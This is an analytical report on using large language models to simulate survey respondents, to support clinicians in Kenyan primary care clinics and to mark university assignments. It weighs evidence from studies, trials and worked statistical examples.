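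Public-sector use is harder to confirm. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to policy, but names no agency that does so. Key's *It’s kind of like magic* (2026) reports a claim by the start-up Aaru that political campaigns use its technology to select candidates. It also reports that Axios cited an Aaru figure on Americans' trust in doctors and nurses without at first telling readers that it came from a simulation.

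### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence for simulation concerns the average effects of survey experiments, in which researchers show different groups different messages and compare their answers. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to answer as representative samples of Americans who had seen each message. They used the difference between the simulated groups' average answers as the predicted effect. Across 70 experiments, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

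The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Correlations stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so data leakage is unlikely to explain them.

However, the predicted effects were systematically too large. A high correlation can hide this error, because multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose three fundraising letters would raise average donations by £1, £2 and £3, and a model predicts £2, £4 and £6. A charity could safely use the predictions to choose the best letter, but if it used them to set a budget, it would expect twice the extra income it would receive. Correlations were also lower in a second collection, of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

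Early evidence on demand also shows errors in magnitude. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a laptop study in which GPT-3.5's estimates of what buyers would pay for storage and memory were 64–90% of the human figures. A manufacturer that used these estimates to set prices would charge too little.

### Tests against polls in 2026

Newer models still make large errors on opinion surveys. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) put nearly 300 questions to twins running on Claude Opus 4.6 and compared the results with three surveys of real people from about the same time. The twins' estimates differed from the survey results by 12 percentage points on average, and by more than 15 points on around 28% of the questions.

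| Share of US adults who | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of how Donald Trump is handling his job | 34% | 46% |
| Consider it acceptable for immigration officers to cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

The errors did not follow a pattern that a user could easily correct. For example, the model somewhat overestimated how many Americans worry about the cost of healthcare but greatly underestimated how many worry about the price of electricity.

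A second test had better results on the most familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes how the polling company Verasight tried to build the strongest simulation it could. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. The researchers drew 1,000 personas from census records and used about 15,000 real interviews to predict each persona's party, ideology and past vote. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each persona was to choose each answer.

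The average error over 16 questions was 6.6 points. It was only 1.8 points for voting intention in the congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of Trump, close to the error of a real poll of 1,000 people, but 12.8 points for how much people had heard about American strikes in Venezuela. The simulation did best on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer and pollsters have already published many results. Organisations have least need of a simulation for those questions. Pew's system missed Trump's approval by 12 points, so one system's success on a question is weak evidence that another will do well on it.

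Results can also depend on how the prompt is written. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason through each persona step by step reduced Verasight's average error from roughly 8.0 to 6.7 points. Adding current news to the prompt made the estimates for most questions less accurate, because the personas' answers all moved towards the national picture in the briefing. Results can also change when the model is updated. In 2023, the same prompt to ChatGPT produced different answers in July than it had in April.

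NTU's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions* describes research which found that models react more sharply than people to small changes in a scenario. A company that simulates reactions to two versions of a slogan may therefore find a difference in response even though real customers would barely notice the change in wording.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether detailed information about each person would solve these problems. Its 19 studies had a total of 1,784 participants, all of whom had already answered over 500 questions. GPT-4.1 received each person's earlier answers and predicted their new ones on 164 outcomes, ranging from privacy preferences to willingness to share a news article.

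To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's by the length of the answer scale, then subtracted the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin whose answer is off by one point scores 0.833. They also measured, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins'.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
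|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers score. The full twins were also not significantly more accurate than a harder baseline, a persona with only demographic facts. They did have a higher correlation, meaning they were better at predicting who would give higher or lower answers than other people.

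A correlation of 0.2 is still too weak for decisions about individuals. Suppose a company uses twins to pick the half of its customers who are keenest on an offer. If the twins' and customers' scores are both normally distributed, about 56 of every 100 customers it picks will really be in the keener half, compared with 50 if it picks at random.

The twins' averages were also unreliable. They differed from the human averages by 0.352 standard deviations, which Peng, Gui and colleagues compare to the error from surveying about ten people. (In these units, the average of n people's answers has a squared error of 1/n, which gives about eight people.) Some errors were consistently in one direction. For example, the twins' answers were more accepting of hiring algorithms than those of the people they imitated, so an employer that tested such a system on twins would underestimate opposition.

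An earlier study, described in *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), reported better results with twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. Measured against how consistently people repeat their own answers, the twins' accuracy on a general social survey was 0.83, compared with 0.74 for personas with only demographic facts. This gain is larger than in the 19 studies, perhaps because interviews are more informative, but the interviews may also have covered some of the same topics as the test questions.

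That study's correlations were also higher, but it calculated them across questions for each person, which is an easier test. If nearly everyone approves of libraries and hardly anyone approves of littering, a twin that reproduces these common opinions will match a person's pattern of answers without using any information about that person.

Better models have not yet solved the problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation in any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

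### How an average can hide other errors

Some simulations get the national average right even though their figures for particular groups are wrong. Suppose a country has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and two simulations estimate support for a policy:

| | Republicans | Democrats | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Simulation A | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| Simulation B | 55% | 45% | 50% |

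Both simulations have the right total because their errors for the two parties cancel out. A campaign that relied on simulation A would ignore the 30% of Democrats who support the policy, while one that relied on simulation B would see little reason to treat the parties differently.

Simulated respondents can make a group's opinions look either too uniform or too evenly split. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that Pew's simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look almost universal. Verasight's simulated respondents pulled each party towards an even split, with errors of 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. The difference may be partly due to how the questions were asked. If a model gives the most likely answer for every Republican persona, 70% support becomes 100%. Verasight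 instead asked for probabilities, which avoids this problem but allows the model to give answers that are too close to even.

The spread of individual answers can also be wrong when the average is right. In 154 of the mega-study's 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's. This can lead a company to set the wrong price. Suppose five customers would pay at most £2, £4, £10, £16 and £18 for a product, and their twins would pay £8, £9, £10, £11 and £12. Both averages are £10. Based on the twins' answers, the company would charge £8 and expect all five to buy, for a total of £40. But only three customers would buy at £8, bringing in £24, while two would buy at £16, bringing in £32.

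A company that uses simulated answers to plan a real trial may also recruit too few people if those answers vary too little. The number of people a trial needs is proportional to the variance of their answers, so if the simulated standard deviation is half the real one, the company will recruit only a quarter of the people it needs.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) helps explain why simulated answers vary less than real ones. Survey researchers regard a person's answer as partly random, because it depends on what comes to mind at the time, and two people who fit the same description can also disagree. A model that answers from the description leaves out much of this variation. Suppose the description explains 10% of the variance in people's answers. A model that gave the exact average for every description would make the best possible predictions, but their standard deviation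 would be only √0.10, or about 32%, of that of people's answers. Adding random variation could restore the spread, but someone would need human answers to know how much to add.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

Predictions that are wrong in these ways can still improve a real survey. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small human sample to measure the model's average error, then corrects the model's estimate for a much larger group. Sociologists know the same idea as the *mixed subjects design*. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace it to a long-established method in survey statistics. The formula is:

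Corrected estimate = (average of f over the large group) + (average of Y − f in the human sample)

Here f is the model's prediction for a person and Y is that person's real answer.

Suppose a supermarket wants to know what share of its customers would buy a new range of ready meals. It has profiles of 20,000 customers and surveys 400 others chosen at random from the same customer base.

1. The model predicts each of the 20,000 customers' chance of saying yes. The average is 44%.
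2. Of the 400 people surveyed, 30% say yes.
3. The model makes predictions for the same 400 people, without seeing their answers. The average is 45%.
4. The average gap between people and model is 30 − 45 = −15 points.
5. The corrected estimate is 44 − 15 = 29%.

The model's predictions were 15 points too high, and the correction removed that bias. The corrected estimate is one point below the survey's 30% because the model predicted that the 400 people surveyed were slightly more likely to buy than the customer base as a whole.

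### When the correction helps

The survey alone already gives an unbiased estimate, so the only reason to add the model is to reduce uncertainty. With n people in the survey and N in the large group, the variance of the corrected estimate is:

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n

The survey's own variance is Var(Y)/n. If N is very large, the model therefore helps when the gaps between people's answers and its predictions vary less than the answers themselves. With r as the correlation between answers and predictions, and SD as standard deviation:

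Var(Y − f) = Var(Y) + Var(f) − 2r × SD(Y) × SD(f)

In the supermarket's survey, Var(Y) is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which gives a standard error of √(0.21/400), or 2.3 points. Suppose the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.5 with people's answers. Then Var(Y − f) is about 0.158, and the standard error of the corrected estimate falls to 2.0 points. The supermarket would have had to survey 528 people instead of 400 to get the same precision without the model.

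If the correlation is only 0.2, close to the average in the digital-twin studies, Var(Y − f) rises to 0.213. The correction then makes the estimate slightly less precise than the survey alone. Multiplying the predictions by a suitable constant before using them prevents this, much as a forecaster can give a weak model a small weight. With the best constant and a very large N, the human sample is worth n/(1 − r²) people:

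| Correlation between answers and predictions | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.8 | 1,111 |

Real gains from language models have been near the bottom of this range. Wei and Zhu tested the method on 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on more than three million people as the large group. For estimates of averages, the best language models added the equivalent of 2.6% more respondents in the health survey and 2.8% in the social survey. A gain of 2.7% would make 400 interviews equivalent to 411. Verasight's 15,000 interviews would cost around $65,000–70,000 on its own panel, or about $4.50 each, so a company could interview eleven more people for about $50. The gain is more useful in a survey as large as the health survey, where 2.6% is equivalent to about 2,000 extra respondents.

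Conventional statistical models trained on earlier survey answers did better, with gains of about 7–12%. But they need past answers to similar questions, which a language model does not. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of about 0.44 with the real answers, about the same as a conventional model trained on 1,000 people. A language model may therefore be most useful for questions that nobody has asked before. Gains for averages do not always carry over to other estimates, and were usually smaller for differences between groups.

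An organisation can also use the size of the gaps between simulated and human answers to decide how to allocate its interviews. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using past surveys to predict which questions will have the most variable gaps, and putting those questions to more people. For experiments, van Loon and Kanopka's *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) provides software that helps researchers divide a budget between human participants and model predictions.

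### Why more simulated answers do not help

In the variance formula, a larger N shrinks only the first term, which is already tiny in the supermarket's case. Raising the number of customer profiles from 20,000 to infinity would reduce the standard error from 1.995 to 1.990 points. The rest of the uncertainty comes from estimating the model's average error with 400 people, and only more interviews can reduce it.

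Without the human sample, the supermarket would have only the model's 44%. A conventional margin of error for the average of 20,000 predictions would be about 0.3 points either way, even though the estimate is about 15 points too high. In practice, when Verasight increased its simulated sample from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude left the error essentially unchanged. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometrics, argues that simulated subjects could fully replace people only if they reproduced human behaviour without error. Otherwise, researchers need answers from at least some real people.

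The people surveyed must also be representative of the customers being estimated. If the supermarket's survey reaches only customers who shop online, the correction will apply their opinions to everyone else. An estimate for a subgroup needs enough interviews within it, because the model's error may differ there. If only 20 of the 400 people live in Wales, the corrected estimate for Wales has a standard error of about nine percentage points, however many Welsh customers the model simulates.

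## A clinical assistant tested in Kenyan clinics

A company can check a simulated survey by interviewing real customers. A model's medical advice is harder to check, because most patients get better whatever the clinician does, and the effects of a mistake may not appear for months. Researchers have studied this at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinicians use a tool called AI Consult. The evidence comes first from a small audit, then from a comparison of written records from thousands of visits, and finally from a randomised trial that followed the patients.

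AI Consult gives one opinion from one model rather than combining opinions from a panel, so averaging does not reduce its errors. The main safeguard is the clinician who reads the advice.

### How the tool works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma who treats everything from colds to high blood pressure, often with no doctor to consult. The officer types each visit into an electronic record. Whenever the officer leaves a completed main field (complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication), the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The prompt includes Kenyan guidelines, Penda's own procedures and examples of mistakes of different severity. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.

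- *Green* means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- *Yellow* means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore.
- *Red* means a possible danger to the patient and appears as a pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

The officer can leave the plan unchanged even after a red alert. The tool does not order tests or prescribe, and the officer remains responsible for the decision.

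Penda took several attempts to reach this design, as Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The first version, in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. Penda's staff audited 100 of its answers, rated 85 of them good or outstanding and found none unsafe. That was a reasonable basis for going further, but Penda was evaluating its own tool, and 100 answers are too few to rule out rare dangerous ones.

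The second version runs in the background of every visit. Penda considered checking the record only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to change them. Penda also made the red alerts less sensitive to gaps in the patient's history, because officers who see too many warnings start to ignore them.

### Rating the records

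From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work mainly at Penda and OpenAI, compared the two halves over what they report as 39,849 visits. (The two groups in their tables add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives one group as 20,859 where the tables have 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits. Nothing depends on the difference.)

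A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits on a five-point scale. The two lowest ratings counted as errors. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made fewer errors in all four areas:

| Area | Reduction in errors | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
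| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

Avoiding one treatment error in every 13.9 visits means a fall of 7.2 percentage points, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. These rates are far higher than the share of patients who said they were not feeling better. When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, that share was 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.234). Only about 39% of patients answered, so even this comparison is uncertain.

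The physicians also disagreed with one another. Their agreement on whether a visit contained a treatment error was 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement doesn't explain the result, since the raters did not know which group a record came from, and noise is more likely to hide a difference than to create one. A more serious worry is that the raters may have shared a preference for fuller notes. The tool encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other. A rater who has only the record cannot tell whether a clinician skipped a chest examination or did one without writing it down.

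GPT-4.1 and o3 rated all the records instead of a sample, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because a language model had been checking the clinicians' notes all along, and the clinicians may have learned to write what such a model rates highly.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading guide to the quality of their care. Those who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medication they wanted.

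OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and the writing. Seven of the 18 authors work there. In its own account, OpenAI concludes that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor". Blinding the raters helps protect against bias, but the company had an interest in finding that its model works and that the remaining difficulties lie in how clinics use it.

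### Getting clinicians to act on the advice

In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16.7% fewer errors in taking histories and 13.8% fewer in choosing tests, but their diagnoses and treatments were not clearly better. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. The software also ran silently for clinicians without access, logging the alerts they would have seen, so Penda could measure this share for both groups. At the start, it was 35–40% in both. Some clinicians acknowledged the pop-ups and carried on, and sometimes the advice arrived too late because the software was slow.

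Penda then made the software faster and chose an enthusiastic colleague at each clinic to coach the others. It also sent each clinician their own rate of unresolved alerts and their ranking among colleagues. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3% in the first month, and may have been zero, but it rose to the 12.7% in the table.

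Penda's safety reviews included two deaths in which the model had raised several red alerts. One patient was a young adult with chest pain, whose clinician was in the comparison group and could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen levels, whose clinician had the tool but may not have seen the alerts, because they did not display reliably that early in the rollout. Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable and report no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

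The coaching may have had side effects. The median visit took 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other group. Clinicians who know that someone is counting their red alerts can also clear an alert by changing the record without changing the care. The share of visits with a red alert at the model's first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning, though that could mean learning medicine or learning what the tool looks for.

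### The randomised trial

Four days after the rollout ended, a stronger test began. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Nature Medicine, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer would remember the tool's advice from one consultation in the next. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis. Two of the authors hold stock options in Penda.

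The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, or a harmful event such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted. Neither group knew which officers had the tool.

The main analysis covers 9,347 of the 9,691 enrolled patients. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). Adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the tool, whereas the raw percentages favour the other group.

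Such a reversal can happen when the groups see patients in different places. Suppose there are two clinics:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) |

The tool reduces failures at both clinics, but the officers who use it have more failures overall because more of their patients are at clinic A. Penda's groups were unevenly spread in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and officers without it saw 401, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is therefore fairer, though it depends more on the statistical model. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment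 failures that was not statistically significant. A listener could easily miss that the AI group had more failures before adjustment.

The estimated effect is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The assistant is unlikely to have greatly reduced or increased failures.

Several features of the trial could have made the tool look less useful than it is. The researchers added no incentives to use it, and the 2025 study had found no clear effect on diagnosis or treatment until Penda started coaching. The timing suggests that the officers were largely the same people as in the rollout. If so, some of the comparison group had just spent eleven weeks with the tool and may have kept what they learned. Penda's standards were also already high, because an earlier reminder system and other efforts had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over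 90%.

### Why a modest benefit is hard to detect

The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that officers can ignore. If the tool instead prevented 23% of failures, groups the size of the trial's would have about 72 failures with the tool and 94 without it. But chance and variation between officers would typically move that gap by about 16 failures in either direction, so a real difference of 22 would often be indistinguishable from chance.

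Hospital admissions and deaths, which matter more and are even rarer, affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the other group. Agweyu and colleagues report simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in these events. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, told NPR it would need about 139,000. The team decided not to extend the trial.

The independent reviewers attributed no serious event to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial had little power to detect rare harms.

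### What changed during consultations

Effects on the written record were easier to detect. The six family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the AI group's diagnoses, notes and treatment plans more highly, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. epocrates' *AI decision support sharpens primary care notes, treatment plans* (2026) describes this as "about 70% more likely", which overstates it. If half of the comparison group's treatment plans were good, odds 1.7 times as high would raise the share to 63%, while a 70% increase in likelihood would raise it to 85%.

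The physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8% mostly or fully safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered the officer's choice justified in 28.4% of cases. The more common mistake at Penda seems to have been disregarding good advice, whereas executives who consult chatbots tend to trust them too much.

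Officers with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnose high blood pressure or spot malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so an improvement could have gone undetected. It is still odd that treatment plans looked clearly better overall when none of the treatments the researchers singled out looked better.

The model cost about $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 per patient lower in the AI group (confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), so the savings may have covered the model's fees. But the researchers made this comparison after the fact, and the $0.04 excludes the record system, staff training and coaching. Patients were equally satisfied in both groups, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both.

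### Checking the notes against the patient

The evidence that decisions improved comes from people who read records. Officers could copy the model's suggestions into their notes, so a better record may partly reflect the model's writing. In two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used a design that gets round this problem. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* describes the steps:

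1. A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a care plan.
2. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker revised it. (The replication page by Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4.)
3. A physician examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. The physician then assessed both versions of the health worker's plan, without knowing which was which.

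Many patients also had laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia or urinary infection, which gave the researchers a standard that did not depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and after 95% of visits they said the advice had helped them provide better care. However, physicians found at least one error in 64% of the original plans and in only about one percentage point fewer of the revised ones. Missing medicines became slightly less common, but useless tests became more common. The advice led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, and only one was positive, although 11% of the patients the researchers screened had the condition.

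Academic physicians then rated the plans for 59 of the patients from written records alone, much as the Kenyan reviewers had. They found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans. The physicians who had met these patients found a drop of about four points, which could be chance. Abaluck and colleagues had chosen the 59 patients because the first ratings showed serious harm or a large change, so the figures don't describe a typical visit. The two groups' ratings can still be compared because they judged the same plans.

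Much of the disagreement was about high blood pressure, which the academics thought more worth treating than the physicians in the clinic did. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians may have had good reason to doubt that more treatment would succeed after talking to the patients.

The health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's, and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. GPT-5 sorted the recommendations, so these figures include any mistakes it made. Missing information was part of the problem. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved a little. More models would not have helped with this, because they would all have read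 the same incomplete note.

The Nigerian result may not apply fully to Penda. The health workers in Nigeria would normally have referred 77% of these patients to a physician, they had no coaching campaign, and the model commented once on a finished plan instead of throughout the visit. Nobody acted on the revised plans, so the study has no patient outcomes. But it shows that people who read notes can see a clear improvement when a physician who met the patient sees hardly any, which makes the better ratings in Kenya less convincing.

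### Are better decisions enough?

Some people would use the tool now rather than wait for a trial of 139,000 people, because it costs four cents and usually gives sound advice. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may barely change the outcomes. Two weeks of follow-up is also short. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent him home and the cold had passed, a trial with a 14-day follow-up would probably have counted the visit as a success.

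Others would first want evidence that the tool makes patients healthier. Agweyu and colleagues say only that better processes may "ultimately translate" into better outcomes, if existing theories of how care improves are correct. The 2025 raters found treatment errors in about half of all visits, yet nearly all the patients who answered the phone felt better, so many of those errors can't have mattered much in the short run. Money and staff time spent on the tool also can't go to things with proven benefits. Abaluck and colleagues conclude in the World Bank's edition of their paper that such support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries.

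How much evidence an organisation needs depends on what it is committing to. Penda has already built the tool and trained its staff, the running cost is small, and two studies have found no sign of harm. It can reasonably keep using the tool, provided it doesn't claim that the tool makes patients healthier. A health ministry introducing it nationally would have to pay for software, training and coaching in clinics that may lack Penda's record system, and better-looking notes are a weak reason to spend that money. epocrates suggests that future trials may need to measure processes or combine several outcomes. If so, having a physician re-examine a few hundred patients, as in Kano, would be more informative than another review of records and far cheaper than following 139,000 people.

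### When the model changes

OpenAI had better models before either Kenyan study was published. The spring rollout used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to OpenAI. The trial also used GPT-4o, and the paper gives the version as the May 2025 release. But enrolment began in April, so either the release date is wrong or the model changed during the trial. By July 2025, when enrolment ended, Korom and colleagues were describing o3 as OpenAI's most capable model for health. The trial results came out eleven months later, and Agweyu and colleagues call them a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

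Replacing the model is technically easy, because AI Consult relies on a prompt rather than special training. Penda would still know when in a visit to show advice, how much coaching clinicians need and how rarely treatment fails, but not how many red alerts the new model would produce or what share of them would be unsafe. Penda adjusted its prompt until GPT-4o gave a tolerable number of warnings, and a more thorough model might flag so many notes that clinicians stopped reading the alerts. The new model would also need to be fast. Penda preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because better advice is useless if it comes too late.

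Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions. They are probably right, but nobody has tested whether patients would benefit. The lack of a clear benefit from GPT-4o is only weak evidence that its successors wouldn't help.

The trial therefore supports using the version that Penda tested. It is also some evidence in favour of a successor, but not enough to justify adopting one without further checks. Penda could run a new model alongside the old one without showing officers its output, as it did for the comparison group in 2025, and have physicians review the cases where the two models disagree. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, alerts and expert ratings, so other developers could make a similar comparison. Such comparisons would show what a new model would have advised, but not whether officers would have followed the advice.

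Such checks may currently be voluntary. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult did not fall under its authority, so Penda could presumably switch models without the regulator's permission.

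## Models that score students and job applicants

People who score essays or job applications have less to check a model against than Penda's clinicians, who could examine the patient before deciding whether to follow the model. No later event shows what mark an essay deserved, and an employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Researchers therefore mostly compare models with human scorers, who often disagree with one another.

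### Marking 761 psychology assignments

*Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) compared marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with those from university staff on 761 pieces of undergraduate psychology work. These were 133 exam essays from Cambridge, 456 pieces of coursework from Manchester Metropolitan University and 172 from Nottingham. Staff had already marked the work for the students' degrees, on the British scale where 70 and above is a First, 60–69 is an upper second and anything under 40 is a fail. The models saw no marked examples, as would normally be the case when a lecturer uses a chatbot.

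The researchers first tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the assignments. The prompts varied in three ways:

- The model received no marking criteria, a short description of each grade, or the university's full rubric.
- It received no information about the usual spread of marks, the actual spread at that university, or the spread plus a warning not to bunch marks in the middle.
- It gave a mark directly, assessed each criterion first, or chose a degree class before choosing a mark.

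For each model, they kept the prompt with the smallest error across the three universities and used it on the other 608 assignments. They combined the models' marks with a simple average and with a weighted one, which gave more influence to models that had been more accurate at that university in the first round. The table gives the rank correlation with the human marks:

| | Cambridge | Manchester Met | Nottingham |
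|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Simple average | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Weighted average | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Neither kind of averaging reliably beat the best single model. On the study's main measure of agreement, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, the weighted average was within 0.011 of the best model at every university, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Averaging still protected against choosing a bad model, as it had in the Kickstarter tournament, since GPT was strongest at Cambridge and weakest at Manchester Met.

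These results look worse when compared with the much simpler method of giving every assignment the university's average mark. That method's typical error (the root of the mean squared error) would be 9.0 points at Cambridge, 11.2 at Manchester Met and 7.0 at Nottingham, compared with 7.3, 10.5 and 6.7 for the weighted average. At Nottingham, GPT and Claude each had a typical error of 7.6 points, more than the 7.0 from using the average mark. Upper seconds made up 36% of the Manchester Met assignments, so giving every assignment 65 would have put 36% in the right degree class, compared with 35% for the weighted average.

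### Errors that averaging left in place

All three models marked weak work too high and strong work too low. Where two human marks differed by ten points, the models' marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points on average. The models marked work that staff had placed below 50 an average of 11.6 points too high, and First-class work an average of 11.9 points too low. With those average errors, a 45 becomes about 57 and a 75 becomes about 63, so two students who were three degree classes apart end up in neighbouring ones.

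An unsure marker who wants to keep errors small would be expected to bunch marks somewhat towards the middle, because a mark there is never very far out. Stretching the weighted average's marks to match the human spread left its average error 1.15 points higher than shifting every mark by the same amount. Adding 3.9 points to all of Claude's marks cut its average error from 7.4 points to 6.7.

Corsi and colleagues also measured how similar the models' errors were in direction and size. The correlation between two models' signed errors (machine mark minus human mark) was 0.90 to 0.93. This overstates the overlap, because both errors are calculated from the same human mark. Controlling for the human mark lowers the correlation to between 0.74 and 0.78, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared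 with the 18.8% expected if their errors were independent.

Even the lower correlation may exaggerate how often the models were wrong together. If a marker gave 62 to an essay that deserved 68, and all three models gave it 67, the study would record a shared error of five points although the models were nearly right. The correlation shows how little averaging can improve agreement with the human marks, which can differ from the marks the essays deserved.

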